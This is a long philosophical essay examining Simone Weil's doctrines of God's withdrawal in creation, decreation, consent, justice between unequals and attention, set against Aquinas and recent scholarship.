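Weil held so strictly to the laws of nature that she called the ordinary notion of miracles "a kind of impiety", because it has God causing an event with no natural cause in between. Thibon objected in a footnote that she extends determinism to all of psychology and overlooks a margin of spontaneity that God has left in nature. This matters to her argument, because a world with some spontaneity might shelter creatures just as well as a fully determined one.

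The sun also has two incompatible meanings in these notes. In one image it evaporates water and stands for God's direct presence, from which necessity protects us, while in the other it shines on everyone alike and stands for necessity itself. This is a problem only if readers try to combine the two images into a theory.

### Light and shadow

A shadow can illustrate how something could exist because God is absent from it. It has a measurable shape and position, but it consists only of missing light. It also depends on light, since there are no shadows in complete darkness. Light cannot enter a shadow to improve or rearrange it, because the shadow disappears wherever light falls. Similarly, on Weil's account, God cannot come closer to creatures to manage their affairs without undoing the creatures themselves.

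Weil herself uses the comparison to a shadow, but for the self more than for the world. She calls the self a shadow "which sin and error cast by stopping the light of God", and says that she mistakes this shadow for a being. The comparison fits creation less well, because a shadow needs something solid to block the light, and before creation there was nothing to block it. God would have to dim the light himself, which is not much like casting a shadow.

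A shadow also has no inner life, so it can't suffer or consent, while the creatures Weil cares about do both. And if creatures were only an absence of light, God could love nothing in them except his own absence. Weil sometimes comes close to saying this, but elsewhere she writes that God "infinitely loves finite things" precisely as finite things, which makes sense only if they are more than an absence.

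### Does God have to make room?

The weakest point in the argument is the claim that God's unlimited presence would leave no room for anything else. Weil counts space among the things that shelter creatures from God, so space is part of creation, and before creation there was no space for God to fill or vacate. The claim sounds obvious because we imagine God filling a space as a gas fills a flask.

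Appealing to God's infinity doesn't help Weil's argument either, because something can be infinite without being everything. The even numbers are infinite, for example, but leave out the odd ones. She has to assume that God is everything in a sense that excludes any other being, which is close to what she set out to show.

Aquinas had given the classical answer in the thirteenth century. He says that God fills every place by giving existence to the things in it, so he doesn't keep them out as a body would. The more God is present, then, the more fully a creature exists, and if he withdrew from a tree, there would be no tree. Aquinas treats action the same way. When fire heats water, the whole effect comes from both God and the fire, in different ways, much as Hamlet kills Polonius and Shakespeare is responsible for the entire scene. God therefore doesn't have to withdraw for creatures to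 act.

Later scholastics added that after creation there are more beings but not more being, because whatever creatures have, they have from God. God and the world together are therefore not more than God alone, so he has no need to shrink to keep the total down. Weil would find this hard to reject, because she writes that everything of value in her is a loan that must be constantly renewed, which implies that the God who renews it has hardly withdrawn.

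The best reply on Weil's behalf starts from a note in which she distinguishes two ways God is present. As Creator, he is present in everything that exists, as soon as it exists. As Spirit, he is present only where the creature cooperates, and she quotes Augustine's saying that he who created us without our help will not save us without our consent. If she means this, she can accept nearly all of Aquinas's position. On this reading, God never stops giving things their existence, but he withholds his rule over them and the kind of presence that would settle every question before they could answer it.

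The note about the screen supports this reading. The "I" evaporates there, and the harm is that nobody would remain who could surrender it. Step 2 of the argument would then be that if God ruled wherever he could, no creature could freely answer him. Making room in this sense has nothing to do with size. A chess teacher who knows the best move at every turn takes up no space on her pupil's side of the board, but the pupil isn't playing unless the teacher keeps some of those moves to herself.

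A follower of Aquinas would say that the teacher is a bad example, because she is one person among others and God is not. Aquinas thought God could move a human will from within, so that the person chooses freely and God still causes the choice. Weil could answer that if God guarantees the person's consent, the person could not really have refused, and that such consent is worthless to a lover who is waiting for it. Aquinas would reply that the person could still have refused. They would then be disagreeing about whether God can cause a free act, which theologians had argued about since Augustine. Weil's position on that question is at least as strong as Aquinas's, and certainly stronger than her claim that God and a stone could not both exist unless God withdrew.

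The reply weakens Weil's claim. She writes that God "in a sense" "renounces being everything", and she means this of the whole creation, most of which never consents to anything. On the weaker reading, God's withdrawal extends to stars and stones only because people need a world that runs by its own laws, in which God does not immediately reward or punish every act.

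## 1941–1942: decreation, the creature's answering renunciation

For Weil, God held back his rule so that creatures could answer him freely, and decreation is the answer she wanted them to give. Matheson notes in *The Madness of Love* (2025) that Charles Péguy, a French poet a generation older than Weil, had already used the word *décréation* in the opposite sense. Weil seems to have come to it through Paul. Christine Hof, whose study of kenosis Matheson builds on, found that the word first appears in the notebooks a few pages after Weil first quotes the hymn about Christ emptying himself.

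### Two definitions

Weil wrote that decreation makes something created "pass into the uncreated", while destruction, a "blameworthy substitute" for decreation, makes it "pass into nothingness". Nothing created can literally become uncreated, because an uncreated thing never began to exist. Christians call only God uncreated, but Weil believed that every creature has an uncreated part, which God kept in his care when he abandoned the rest. She apparently means that a person can stop living as a separate being and live from that part instead.

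In a New York notebook that Matheson quotes, Weil compares a human being to a pane of glass, whose best state is complete transparency. She imagines a stained pane thinking itself superior to a clean one because light passes through the clean one as if nothing were there. Washing a window and smashing it both remove the stains and let more light into the room, but smashing it destroys the window.

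Decreation is meant to mirror God's act of creation. He renounced being everything, and Weil says that "we should renounce being something". The parallel is loose, since God gave up power he really had and people give up a divinity they only imagined. It also makes creation seem pointless. If God withdrew so that creatures could exist, and they then withdraw so that he can return, the two acts seem to cancel out.

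Weil answers by comparing God to a father who gives his child something so that the child can give him a birthday present. The father is no richer afterwards, but he has received a present from his child, which he could not have got by keeping his money. The comparison shows how returning a gift can have a point. It also suggests that the child should still exist after giving the present, because no father wants his child to vanish. Weil has a grimmer comparison too, in which existence is like a fairy-tale trap that tests a character by offering a gift that is fatal to accept. The birthday present fits her account of a loving God much better.

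### The one thing a person can give

Weil argues that people own nothing except "the power to say 'I'", because chance can strip them of everything else. Illness can take away intelligence, and a lost war can take home, rank and even character. Since nobody can give what they don't own, the "I" is all that anyone can offer God. Anything else called an offering, she says, is a mislabelled assertion of the "I" that compensates for what was given up, as when a man gives away a fortune and thinks more of himself afterwards.

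This argument is weak for gifts in general. I can still share bread today that a thief might steal tomorrow, and a hungry neighbour who eats it has received something. The argument works better for gifts to God, who needs no bread and, in Weil's view, supplied it in the first place. Her student dissertation had described the self as a power to refuse belief. She now concludes that the one free act available to this self is to give itself up.

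The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Weil's "I", by which she doesn't mean the body or the mind, with bad reasoning that most people do without noticing: if something happened to me, the world would cease to matter, so nothing can happen to me. *Decreation* (Henderson, 2023) identifies the "I" with the subject who prefers some objects and outcomes to others, and describes decreation as trying not to want any particular one of them.

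Henderson uses Weil's remarks about bread and gold to explain how decreation might begin. A hungry person wants bread for its nourishment, and once they have eaten enough, the rest holds no more good for them. People don't notice any such limit with gold. They come to believe that they could not live without it, and a burglar can then take away what they live for. Weil thought that if she could see every limited thing as limited, nothing in her thoughts would come from the "I" any longer. Much of decreation therefore consists of seeing things accurately.

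The same perception leads to consent to necessity. Nobody can disobey necessity, so consenting to it does not change what happens. Someone who consents stops judging the rest of the world by whether it serves their own plans. Weil says we should see ourselves, "including the purposes we bear within us", as one term in the relations among things. If rain ruins a harvest festival, both the rain and the organisers' disappointment are facts, and neither is an injustice.

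Weil did not think anyone could achieve decreation by trying. "The harder one wills, the more one is oneself," she wrote in New York, and Matheson stresses that in the notebooks God does the decreating, with the creature's consent. So when Weil speaks of destroying the "I" ourselves, this is shorthand for consenting to let grace destroy it.

### The unwelcome third

Weil thinks God wants people to withdraw because the self stands between him and the world. She compares herself to a third person in the company of an engaged couple, who ought to leave so the two can be together. The couple are God and whatever surrounds her, including the ground she walks on, the sea she hears and the people she meets. As long as something in her says "I", she keeps them from each other. If she knew how to withdraw, even the table in front of her would have the good fortune of being seen by God.

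She explains what she would then be by imagining herself blindfolded and feeling the table with the point of a pencil. Weil wanted to be for Christ what the pencil would be for her. A person exploring a table this way notices the table and soon forgets the pencil, though she could feel nothing without it. Descartes had used a blind man's stick as a similar example.

For Weil, God is present as Spirit only where a creature cooperates. Her withdrawal therefore adds contact through someone who has agreed to it, even though an all-knowing God hardly needs the pencil to learn about the table. The particular person matters too, because God loves the view of creation that "can only be seen from the point where I am", and every creature that obeys perfectly is a "special, unique, irreplaceable form" of his presence.

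The comparison with the engaged couple works less well, because it leaves Weil out of the creation that God loves. In the same notes she says she can't see why God should love her, when even human affection for her "can only be a mistake". This is sad, but it isn't an argument, because if God loves the people she meets by chance, he presumably also loves her, since they meet her by chance too.

### Doing only what one cannot help doing

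Henderson's central question is how anyone can act in the world after giving up the self. Weil never meant decreation as a retreat from action. She wrote about it while trying to get back into the war, and she found her model in a poem about a battle.

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, the warrior Arjuna sees relatives in the opposing army and refuses to fight. The god Krishna teaches him to fight while renouncing the fruits of his actions. J. P. Little, who wrote her 1970 doctoral thesis on Weil, discusses the poem's effect on Weil in Collins and Little's interview, *Weil's Single-Minded Commitment to Truth*. Weil read it closely from 1940, when she had to decide what part to take in the war. She concluded that the choice people believe they have between several actions is an illusion. Once they take account of necessity, they see that the situation requires one action, and the ego has no part in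 deciding on it. Little calls this "non-acting action" and insists that it does not withdraw anyone from action.

Weil's favourite examples are ordinary. She says that if a wounded man is dying of thirst and there is water nearby, a ruffian would give him some just as a saint would. She also tells of a Breton ship's boy who, when a journalist asked how he had been able to do something brave, replied, "There was nothing else for it." Weil calls this the purest heroism and thinks it is more common among the poor. In a Russian legend she liked, Saint Nicholas crosses the steppe to meet God and arrives late because he could not help stopping to free a peasant's cart from the mud.

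For Weil, the necessity lay in how the boy saw the situation. Someone else on the same deck might have stayed where they were, and people can learn to see better. Weil compares action to the pointer on a pair of scales. Pushing the pointer with a finger gives a false reading, so anyone who wants it to move has to change the weights. She likewise advises people not to force themselves to do more good than they are irresistibly moved to do. They should instead attend to things properly, so that more and more good acts become ones they cannot help doing.

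The rule against forcing oneself is strange for anyone whose inclinations are still wrong. A man who feels no pull to visit his sick mother should probably go anyway, and once there he may find that he wanted to. Weil partly allows for this. She says that strictly carrying out ordinary human duties is a condition of withdrawing, because it wears away the ropes that tie a person to the self. The rule seems to apply to actions beyond those duties.

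People also say "I couldn't help it" after losing their temper, so Weil distinguishes obeying gravity, where imagination drives a person to fill some emptiness, from obeying "the relationship of things". To tell them apart, she suggests contemplating a possible act while motionless and attentive. If the act is evil, the temptation will wear out. If it is good, the person will eventually be unable to help doing it. The test fits the common experience that anger fades when people look at it directly. But someone can also brood on revenge for years until they feel they have no choice. Weil would say that they were imagining rather than attending. She may be right, but then the test works only for people who can already tell attention from imagination, which the people who most need the test usually can't do.

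Leaving the ego out of an action may purify the person who acts, but it does not help the person the action harms. In the *Gita*, for example, Arjuna comes to see that he must kill his cousins.

### When someone else destroys the "I"

Affliction can also destroy the "I", and from a distance the result may look like decreation. In Weil's account, an "I" wounded from outside first revolts like an animal at bay. When it is half dead, it wants only to be finished off. If somebody's kindness then wakes it, the pain returns, and the sufferer may hate the person who was kind. Weil thought this explained why people who have fallen very low are sometimes vindictive toward those who help them. Once the "I" is completely dead, the person accepts kindness as a cat or dog accepts food, and tries to get as much as possible.

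She calls this condition "egoism without an 'I'". A person crushed by affliction may be more selfish than before, because staying alive is the only attachment left, but has lost the spare energy that free will needs, and with it the ability to say yes or no to anything. Weil's example is the enslaved people of a captured city. Having lost both past and future, they might risk crucifixion to steal a chicken, though they had perhaps been less ready to risk death defending their town. Someone who consents to give up the "I", by contrast, loses the greed but keeps the ability to consent.

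Weil thinks consent can change what affliction does to a person. Those who have already begun to give up the "I", and who for love of God refuse to give in to revolt, turn the destruction from outside into one from within. She does not blame those who break. The point at which someone breaks, she says, is probably a fact of nature, like a gift for mathematics, and nobody deserves credit for being strong. She also says that no one can tell whether another person's "I" is dead or merely unconscious. Love without a trace of condescension might still revive it, so there is never a good reason to give up on anyone.

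Because decreation depends on consent, nobody can perform it on anyone else. Weil tells herself to uproot herself and go into exile from every earthly country, but she calls doing this to other people an *ersatz* of decreation. Matheson notes that she says the same of imposing sorrow on others. Weil had real cases in mind, since she thought France had cut whole peoples off from their past in Indochina and Polynesia. A colonial official or a spiritual director may separate people from their home and habits, but a loss imposed this way is not their own renunciation.

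Weil also excludes suicide from decreation. She remarks that a man who attempts it and recovers is no more detached than he was before, and she suspects that suicide is always imaginary in this sense. In New York she wrote that people have the right to destroy only what belongs to them, which is their will and not their body. Whatever happened at Ashford, she had already written that killing the body was not decreation, though many readers have taken her death there as a demonstration of the doctrine.

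### How much of the self has to go?

Weil often writes as though nothing of a person should remain. "May God grant me to become nothing," she prays in one note. In New York she wrote what she called an example of a prayer, which Matheson discusses at length. In it she asks to be unable to will any movement, like a total paralytic, and to receive no sensations, like someone blind and deaf. She ends by asking God to tear her body and soul away for his own use, and to leave nothing of her except the tearing, or else nothingness.

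In between, however, she asks that her body move or keep still in perfect conformity with God's will, that her senses register his creation accurately, and that her mind connect ideas "in fullest lucidity". A deaf paralytic could do little of this. If the two halves belong together, she wants her faculties to work better than ever but no longer be her own.

Several scholars read decreation in roughly this way. Vetö's *The Religious Metaphysics of Simone Weil*, long the standard study, treats decreation as central to her metaphysics. Grima (2020), in *To Personalise or not to Personalise*, cites Vetö for the view that people come into relation with God by purifying their personhood, so that the "I" is no longer an obstacle. Little describes consenting to the death of the ego, and gives a labourer's daily contact with matter as an example. For Henderson, a decreated person becomes a mediation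 between God and creation. She borrows the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart's figure of a virgin who is also a wife. The soul is a virgin because it is nothing in itself, and a wife because God works in the world through it.

Yoon Sook Cha is less willing to explain the disappearance away. In *Decreation and the Ethical Bind* (2017), she asks how giving up the self can open a way to another person if the "I" that must hear the other's claim vanishes just as the claim is made. According to Matheson, Cha leaves this problem unresolved and concludes that decreation offers no rules for behaviour, since one doesn't exactly do anything. She suggests that it may happen mainly in reading and writing, which is hard to reconcile with Weil's example of the ship's boy. Cha grounds obligation in the vulnerability that all people share, and Von Der Ruhr objects in his review of the book that Schopenhauer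 or Camus could have said as much without any God.

Matheson agrees with him that the Christian setting is essential, and she resists readers who turn decreation into ordinary unselfishness. In her view it does annihilate the possessive will, but as an offering within a love between God and the soul. Lawson goes furthest in the other direction and calls decreation an expansion of the self, which might come to include the surrounding earth. The idea is attractive, but it is an odd description of Weil's view, since she compared the soul to a gas because she thought its tendency to expand was a fault.

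The notebooks support both sides. Weil writes that she does not "in the least" want the created world to fade from her view, only that it should stop showing itself to her personally, which describes an end to self-centredness. But she also complains that wherever she goes, she disturbs the silence of heaven and earth with her breathing and her heartbeat. Breathing is not selfish, and only her death would end that disturbance.

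Marc De Kesel's objection that consent needs someone to give it may settle the question. In *Effacing the Self* (2023), he argues that Weil gets stuck in an endless act of self-destruction that always requires the self it is meant to destroy. Matheson answers that this counts as failure only if Weil expected to finish. Like Marguerite Porete, the medieval mystic with whom Matheson compares her, Weil thought of giving up the self as a lifelong struggle.

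That reply explains why decreation never ends, but not who carries it out. A king can use his royal authority to abdicate without paradox, since giving up that authority is his last use of it. But Weil says that God is perpetually begging back the existence he gives, so the creature has to keep renouncing it, and someone must remain to do the renouncing. She sometimes hints that the uncreated part of the soul does the consenting. In that case God is consenting to himself, and the creature whose answer he was waiting for has not given one.

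Weil avoids this result only if decreation removes less than her strongest phrases suggest. She writes that "God can love in us only this consent to withdraw", and God can love that consent only if it still exists. On this reading, decreation removes the claim to be the centre and the private will that serves it. This is still far more than most people mean by unselfishness, since it includes giving up satisfaction at one's own good deeds, the hope of heaven, and if possible the knowledge that one is doing good at all. The notes about breathing and nothingness don't fit this reading, and it seems better to admit that than to soften them.

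### The slave as a model

Some of Weil's comparisons for this obedience are disturbing. She calls the slave "in a sense a model", because she thinks the lowest things resemble the highest. She imagines a master sending a slave to bring help to someone in distress. The slave might have to walk barefoot over nails to get there, and he would suffer, but Weil says he would not be doing anything, because the help comes from the master. She wants people to serve God in this way when they act, and to love him when they contemplate.

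The call to renounce the self would suit a slave-owner very well. Feminist critics, whose case Matheson takes seriously, point out that societies have always demanded more self-sacrifice from some people than from others, especially from women and racial minorities. Such a call serves people badly when they have only recently won the right to a self.

Matheson replies that the hymn in Philippians is about someone who has divine power and lets it go, and that nobody can empty themselves of what they don't have. This protects the powerless, but it makes decreation an exercise for the powerful, whereas Weil thought everyone was born with a false divinity to lose. Her account of that false divinity supports a stronger reply. In her 1942 essay on the implicit love of God, she asks people to recognise that all points in the world are equally centres. A slave who did so would stop treating himself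 as the centre, but he would have no reason to put his master there, because his own hunger would count for exactly as much as his master's.

Weil also says that the obedience must be "to necessity and not to force", and mentions the terrible void in slaves. The distinction is hard to apply because, for her, necessity governs society too, so an overseer's whip is as much a part of it as the weather. Little distinguishes necessity in the order of things, which liberates, from the "false necessity" of social injustice, which people must oppose in every way they can. One could ask whether an action would still need doing if the person giving the orders went away. Sailors have to take in sail before a storm whether or not the captain shouts at them, but factory workers have to work for piece rates only because a manager set them. By this standard, Weil's own hero, Arjuna, is a doubtful case,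 because on Little's account his duty to fight came from his warrior caste, and caste is a human arrangement.

Weil writes that "we can never know that God commands a certain thing," so nobody who accepts her view can order another person about in God's name. Unlike Arjuna, who had a god to tell him what to do, Weil's reader has only a procedure. One silences one's desires and opinions, thinks "Thy will be done" with the whole soul, and then does whatever one feels sure of, though one may be mistaken.

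Weil says that if her eternal salvation lay on the table in front of her, she would not reach for it without orders, yet she also says that she could never be certain of having received any. Her solution is that the intention to obey saves people, "whatever we do", so long as they place God infinitely above themselves and never think that what they have done is good. Those who take their own heart for God, she says, are damned whatever they do. This rules out the ordinary fanatic, who is sure that his deeds are good, but a humble person could meet these conditions and still do terrible harm.

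Weil herself found the warning hard to heed. She drew up a plan for a corps of front-line nurses and repeatedly asked to be sent on a dangerous mission. Little says that she regarded this as a vocation that bound nobody else, but that no one had the right to refuse her. By her own rule, she could not have known that this vocation came from God.

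## Spring 1942: love that refuses to command

Weil thought nobody could be certain that God had given them a particular order. The gospels do contain one general order, to love God, but it puzzled her because most people have never met God and can hardly love someone who isn't there. In "Forms of the Implicit Love of God", an essay in *Attente de Dieu* (the French original of *Waiting for God*), Weil (1942) concludes that people first love God indirectly, through things in which he is secretly present: their neighbour, the beauty of the world and religious ceremonies. She adds friendship with some hesitation. She thinks it better that no belief accompany these loves until God makes himself known, because a belief that falls short of certainty is unworthy of him.

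The essay is therefore relevant to people with no religion as well. In the notebooks, God's withdrawal mostly concerns God and the soul, but here it becomes a standard for how anyone with power should treat someone without it.

### A God who could command and doesn't

Weil returns to the Athenians at Melos and their claim that everyone commands wherever they can. She replies that, very rarely, someone who could command refrains out of pure generosity, and that what is possible for a human being is possible for God. One such case would refute the Athenians' claim, but it would show only that God could refrain from commanding. Weil admits that motives are hard to establish. She adds that if anyone could prove a case of pure generosity, people would generally admire it, and that whatever people can admire is possible for God. This argument is weaker, because readers admire heroes in novels for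 things nobody could do.

She thinks the state of the world offers surer proof. The world contains no pure good, so either God is not almighty, or he is not wholly good, or he does not command everywhere he has the power to. Weil chooses the last. In *Dios se retira, Dios desciende*, a study of the essay, Caum Aregay (2011) hears an echo of the dilemma about evil traditionally ascribed to Epicurus. Weil's argument, like her reasoning in the notebooks, assumes that God exists.

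The passage on creation follows directly. In it, Weil repeats that God created by withdrawing, and that God together with all his creatures is less than God alone. She means that creatures replace part of what was there instead of adding to it. God emptied himself of a part of being and let things worth infinitely less than himself exist, much as a gold bar loses value when someone swaps some of the gold for lead.

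She supports this with a verse from Revelation about a lamb slain from the foundation of the world, which she takes to mean that God's sacrifice began with creation. The verse is ambiguous. Caum Aregay cites the scholar Forni, who points out that Weil follows the Greek and the Latin Vulgate, as medieval Franciscans did, while the official translation makes the verse about the predestination of the wicked.

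If creation was a loss, nothing in creation can make up for that loss. Weil says that God denied himself for us so that we could deny ourselves for him, and that this response, which we are free to refuse, is the only possible justification for the "madness of love" in the creative act. The whole doctrine therefore depends on the creature's consent. If God obtained that consent by force or trickery, he would have given up part of himself for nothing.

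In the same passage, Weil gives a test for whether a religion is true. Religions that have conceived of God's voluntary distance are true, whatever language they use, and those whose god commands wherever he has the power are false. She calls the false ones idolatrous even when they have only one god. Idolatry usually means worshipping an image or some other created thing, but on her account people who worship an invisible creator because he is the strongest being are also idolaters, since they worship force.

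The test is better than her use of it. She says that among the Romans and the Hebrews, the strong sincerely believed their cause was more just than that of the weak. But in the Hebrew Bible, God commands the Israelites to love the stranger because they were strangers in Egypt, which requires the strong to remember what it was like to be weak. She is more consistent about the Church. She wants religion to be present everywhere, including in courts and factories, but only if it confines itself to supernatural love and gives up any totalitarian claim. She considers it very grave to push someone to change religion, and infinitely graver to put official pressure on conquered peoples to do so.

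### Justice between unequals

Weil thinks the Athenians were right that people naturally consider justice only when neither side can impose its will. She adds that only justice can then make the two wills coincide. She recalls that Spartan law defined justice as mutual consent, and that balanced scales are the ancient symbol of justice. Once one side is much stronger, only one will is left. She sees no difference between throwing a stone to drive off a dog and telling a slave, "Chase that dog away," because in both cases a man wills something and matter obeys.

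When one party is stronger than the other, supernatural justice requires the stronger to behave exactly as though they were equals, down to "the slightest details of accent and attitude". Weil explains why such care is needed by comparing the weaker party to water that stays liquid below freezing point until a small knock turns it to ice. A tone of voice can just as suddenly turn a person at someone else's mercy back into a thing. An employer who wants a favour from a worker she could dismiss would have to ask as she would ask a colleague with a secure post, and take a refusal in the same way.

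Only someone with power can practise this justice. The Melians could not show it to Athens because they had no power to conquer it. The God whom the just person imitates is likewise, in Weil's words, "conceived as all-powerful". This justice is also closer to God's act than decreation is, since an Athenian general who spared Melos would have given up real power, while decreation gives up an imagined divinity.

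Weil guards against condescension by refusing to separate justice from love. The gospel calls people who fed the hungry "the just", and she thinks we invented the distinction between justice and charity because it excuses anyone who has bread from giving it away. A man who gives some anyway can then be pleased with himself, and whoever receives it either owes him nothing or has to thank him abjectly. If feeding the hungry is just, the giver has done nothing extra. Ordinary almsgiving, she says, buys the recipient. She is therefore surprised that a man with bread can give a piece to someone starving with a different gesture from the one people use when they buy something, though the giving itself doesn't surprise her.

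Weil gives the weaker party a different task. Someone whom a stronger person treats as an equal should recognise that the two are not equal in strength and that the other's generosity is the only reason for the treatment. She calls this recognition gratitude, and compares thanking someone for mere justice to thanking God for his great glory. In her view justice is beautiful, and while a bystander can only admire it, the person who benefits is in contact with it and almost feeds on it. She insists that such gratitude leaves pride intact. It differs from the natural sympathy of the weak for the strong, which lets the weak borrow an imaginary strength.

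This is honest about where power lies, but it can leave the weaker party in a bad position. A slave whose master speaks to him as an equal is still a slave, and if he must remember that only his master's generosity protects him, he will probably watch his master's moods closely. Weil's rule covers how to behave within an unequal relationship, but not when people ought to end the inequality. Sometimes they can't, as with a surgeon and an unconscious patient. Where they can, good behaviour by the strong is a poor substitute for laws that bind the strong. Within a year, Weil was writing about consent in government.

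She asks still more of people whom the strong treat unjustly. They should understand that the treatment differs from justice but conforms to necessity and to the mechanism of human nature, and they should remain "without submission and without revolt". As a rule of conduct, this would have forbidden the Melians to fight. But Weil was then trying to get back into the war against Germany, so she more likely meant an inner attitude. A prisoner can plan his escape without believing that the guards are right and without being consumed by rage at them. Even so, she is asking for great composure from people who, by her own account, are least capable of it because of their affliction.

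### The man by the roadside

Someone could obey a rule that only forbids commanding by leaving everyone alone. In Luke's parable of the Good Samaritan, robbers strip a traveller, beat him and leave him half dead. A priest and a Levite see him and pass by on the other side. Neither commands him to do anything. Then a Samaritan, from a people Jesus' listeners despised, dresses the man's wounds, takes him to an inn and pays for his care.

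Weil describes the victim as a bit of flesh, naked, inert and bleeding beside a ditch, with no name. Passersby hardly notice this thing, and a few minutes later they don't even know they noticed it. One man stops and pays attention, and everything he does afterwards is "only the automatic effect of this moment of attention".

In an essay on school studies in the same book, Weil describes attention as suspending one's thought and leaving it empty, so that it can receive its object as it is. She observes that pupils told to pay attention frown and hold their breath, and two minutes later can't say what they were attending to. Attending to someone in affliction means being able to ask, "What are you going through?" In the Grail legend, the holy stone belongs to whoever first puts this question to its wounded guardian. Asking it requires seeing the person as an individual rather than a specimen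 of the class labelled "unfortunate". Weil thinks very few people can do this, and that warmth and pity are not enough.

The Samaritan's attention is a renunciation because he spends energy on something that will not extend his power. Weil reasons that whatever people want, they want first to be able to want it freely. Affliction has taken this ability from the man in the ditch. To want it restored to him, the Samaritan has to put himself in the man's place, and so briefly share the condition of a thing. His attention then brings into existence another person who is independent of him, as God's withdrawal did.

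She takes this parallel surprisingly literally. She writes that God thought of what did not exist, and by thinking of it made it exist. In the same way, creative attention means "really paying attention to what does not exist", because there is no humanity in the flesh at the roadside. She reports that when black slaves in America injured a foot, they said it didn't matter because it was the master's foot. She also quotes a Spanish song in which the surest way to become invisible is to become poor.

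The wounded man's humanity, however, must be there before anyone stops. Otherwise the priest and the Levite only walked past an object, and it is hard to see what they did wrong. In the essay on studies, Weil says that the sufferer is a human being exactly like us whom affliction has struck. Her remark about listening shows better what attention can create. She says that the afflicted notice they have a voice when someone really listens to them, and that otherwise they would have no occasion to find out. The Samaritan gives the man back his place among people who answer him when he speaks, rather than making a human being out of nothing.

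A 1973 experiment bears on her claim that help follows automatically. The psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent Princeton seminary students to another building to give a talk, in some cases on this parable. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a great hurry. Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had not taken in that the man might need them, which is what Weil would expect. But they thought others had realised this and gone on because someone was waiting for them. Weil could say that these students looked without truly attending, but then "attention" would mean whatever kind of looking leads to help, and her claim would be true by definition.

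The parable answers the charge that refusing to command means standing by. The Samaritan interferes a good deal, even moving the man without permission, since a half-dead man can't give any, but he does so to restore the man's ability to say yes or no. He then pays the bill at the inn and leaves, making no further claim on him. Henderson names the part of her study on action after the essay's image of a piece of bread passing from one person to another, which Weil compares to communion. But the bread has to be given for the hungry person's sake. Weil says that anyone who gives it for the love of God has already had his reward, and that Christ thanks those who did not know whom they were feeding.

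In Luke's story, the Samaritan arrives after the robbers have gone. If he had arrived earlier, he would have had to fight them or watch. Weil doesn't discuss this, but she does hold that the strong can be just to the weak by harming them as well as by helping them, and she devotes several pages to punishment. In her view, a just court attends to the accused as a person, aims to preserve his power of free consent, and seeks his consent to the penalty. She contrasts this with real courts, where an uneducated defendant stammers in front of judges who don't listen and who interrupt him in elegant language.

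Her conclusions are much less attractive. She says that a death sentence for a slight offence, carried out in the right spirit, would be less horrible than six months in prison is now. She also retells a Hindu story in which King Rama, an incarnation of God, kills a low-caste man for practising religious austerities forbidden to his caste. The dead man's soul appears and thanks him. Weil grants that the execution was in one sense entirely unjust, yet says it had all the power of a sacrament. But a god who kills a man to enforce caste rules is commanding wherever he has the power to, so by her own test his worshippers should be idolaters. Killing the man also ends his power to consent, unless his soul lives on, as it does in the story.

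### Beauty, power and friendship

The essay also gives a new reason why people want to command. In 1934 Weil had blamed competition, and in the notebooks she compared the soul to an expanding gas. Here she traces the love of power to a love of beauty. Rulers want to establish an order among the people and things around them because such an order resembles that of the universe. Louis XIV, she remarks, cared for nothing outside war except festivals and architecture. Such people are never satisfied, because they want the beauty of the whole universe but control only a corner of it. This explains a planner or a founder of cities better than a bully, who may have no order in mind.

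Beauty calls for a different response, since it offers only itself to look at. Weil says children feel this when they gaze at a cake for a long time and then eat it almost with regret. She suggests that vices and crimes may nearly always be attempts to eat what people should only look at. She judges sexual wrongs in the same way, and says they all come down to wanting, to some degree, to do without the other person's consent. For her, doing without it altogether is by far the most dreadful human crime, and settling for consent that comes from "a low or superficial region of the soul" is a lesser crime, but still a crime.

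Friendship is the hardest case because friends need each other. Weil observes that people become attached to others either because they seek some good in them or because they cannot do without them, and that the first often turns into the second, as with opium. In Molière's *The School for Wives*, Arnolphe buys a little girl to bring her up as a good wife, and ends up miserable because he can't live without her.

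Weil thinks need leads to domination because everyone's central good is the free disposal of oneself. Someone who needs another person is at that person's mercy unless he owns her. Either he surrenders his own freedom, which Weil calls idolatry because people have the right to surrender it only to God, or he wants the other person to lose hers. Weil thinks that, by nature, nobody who needs someone can want both of them to stay free. Friendship is the "miracle" by which people do want this. A friend looks from a distance, without coming closer, at someone who is as necessary to him as food.

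Weil prizes other people's freedom because of how she understands creation. God gave us autonomy so that we could give it up for love, and so we must want our fellow creatures to keep theirs. She writes that anyone who is perfectly obedient regards free choice in other people as infinitely precious.

She draws severe rules from this. Friends should not wish to please each other, or even enjoy holding the same opinions. If one person has no goodwill at all, the other should suppress their own affection out of respect for free consent. The first rule is absurd, because it implies that cooking a friend's favourite dish would spoil the friendship. The rule about opinions is more perceptive than it looks, because someone who enjoys being agreed with has a reason to hope that the friend won't change her mind.

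Friendship also seems to conflict with impartial charity, since friends prefer each other to strangers. Weil replies that a friend loves one person as he would like to be able to love everyone, much as a geometer studies one triangle to learn about all triangles. She claims that anyone who wants more than one being to remain free wants this for everyone. That is too optimistic, because slave-owners have had loyal friends whose independence they respected. She could deny that these were friendships in her sense, but she would still need to argue for the step from a few people to everyone.

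Weil finally calls God "the friend par excellence". He gave his creatures an absolute freedom to consent or refuse, so that there could be something like equality between him and them across the infinite distance. Her God should then meet the standard she sets for human friends and lovers.

### Persephone and the snare of beauty

In the same essay, Weil writes that the soul's natural love of beauty is the trap God uses most often to open the soul. She illustrates this with the myth of Persephone (also called Korê), the daughter of the Greek goddess Demeter. The scent of a narcissus made the sky, the earth and the sea smile, and when the girl reached for the flower, the trap closed on her. Weil says she had fallen into the hands of the living God. By the time she came out, she had eaten the pomegranate seed that bound her to him for ever.

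In the *Homeric Hymn to Demeter*, Zeus has the flower put there as a lure, and Hades, the god of the dead, carries Persephone off screaming. She later tells her mother that he forced her to eat the seed. Weil's version leaves out the scream and the force. In *Simone Weil's Violent Grace*, Pirruccello (1996) examines the imagery of rape that Weil uses for the action of grace on the soul. She notes that Weil describes the brutal physical reality of rape, which others who write about it often ignore. The myth is therefore hard to treat as a harmless ornament, especially in an essay that counts bypassing consent as the worst of crimes.

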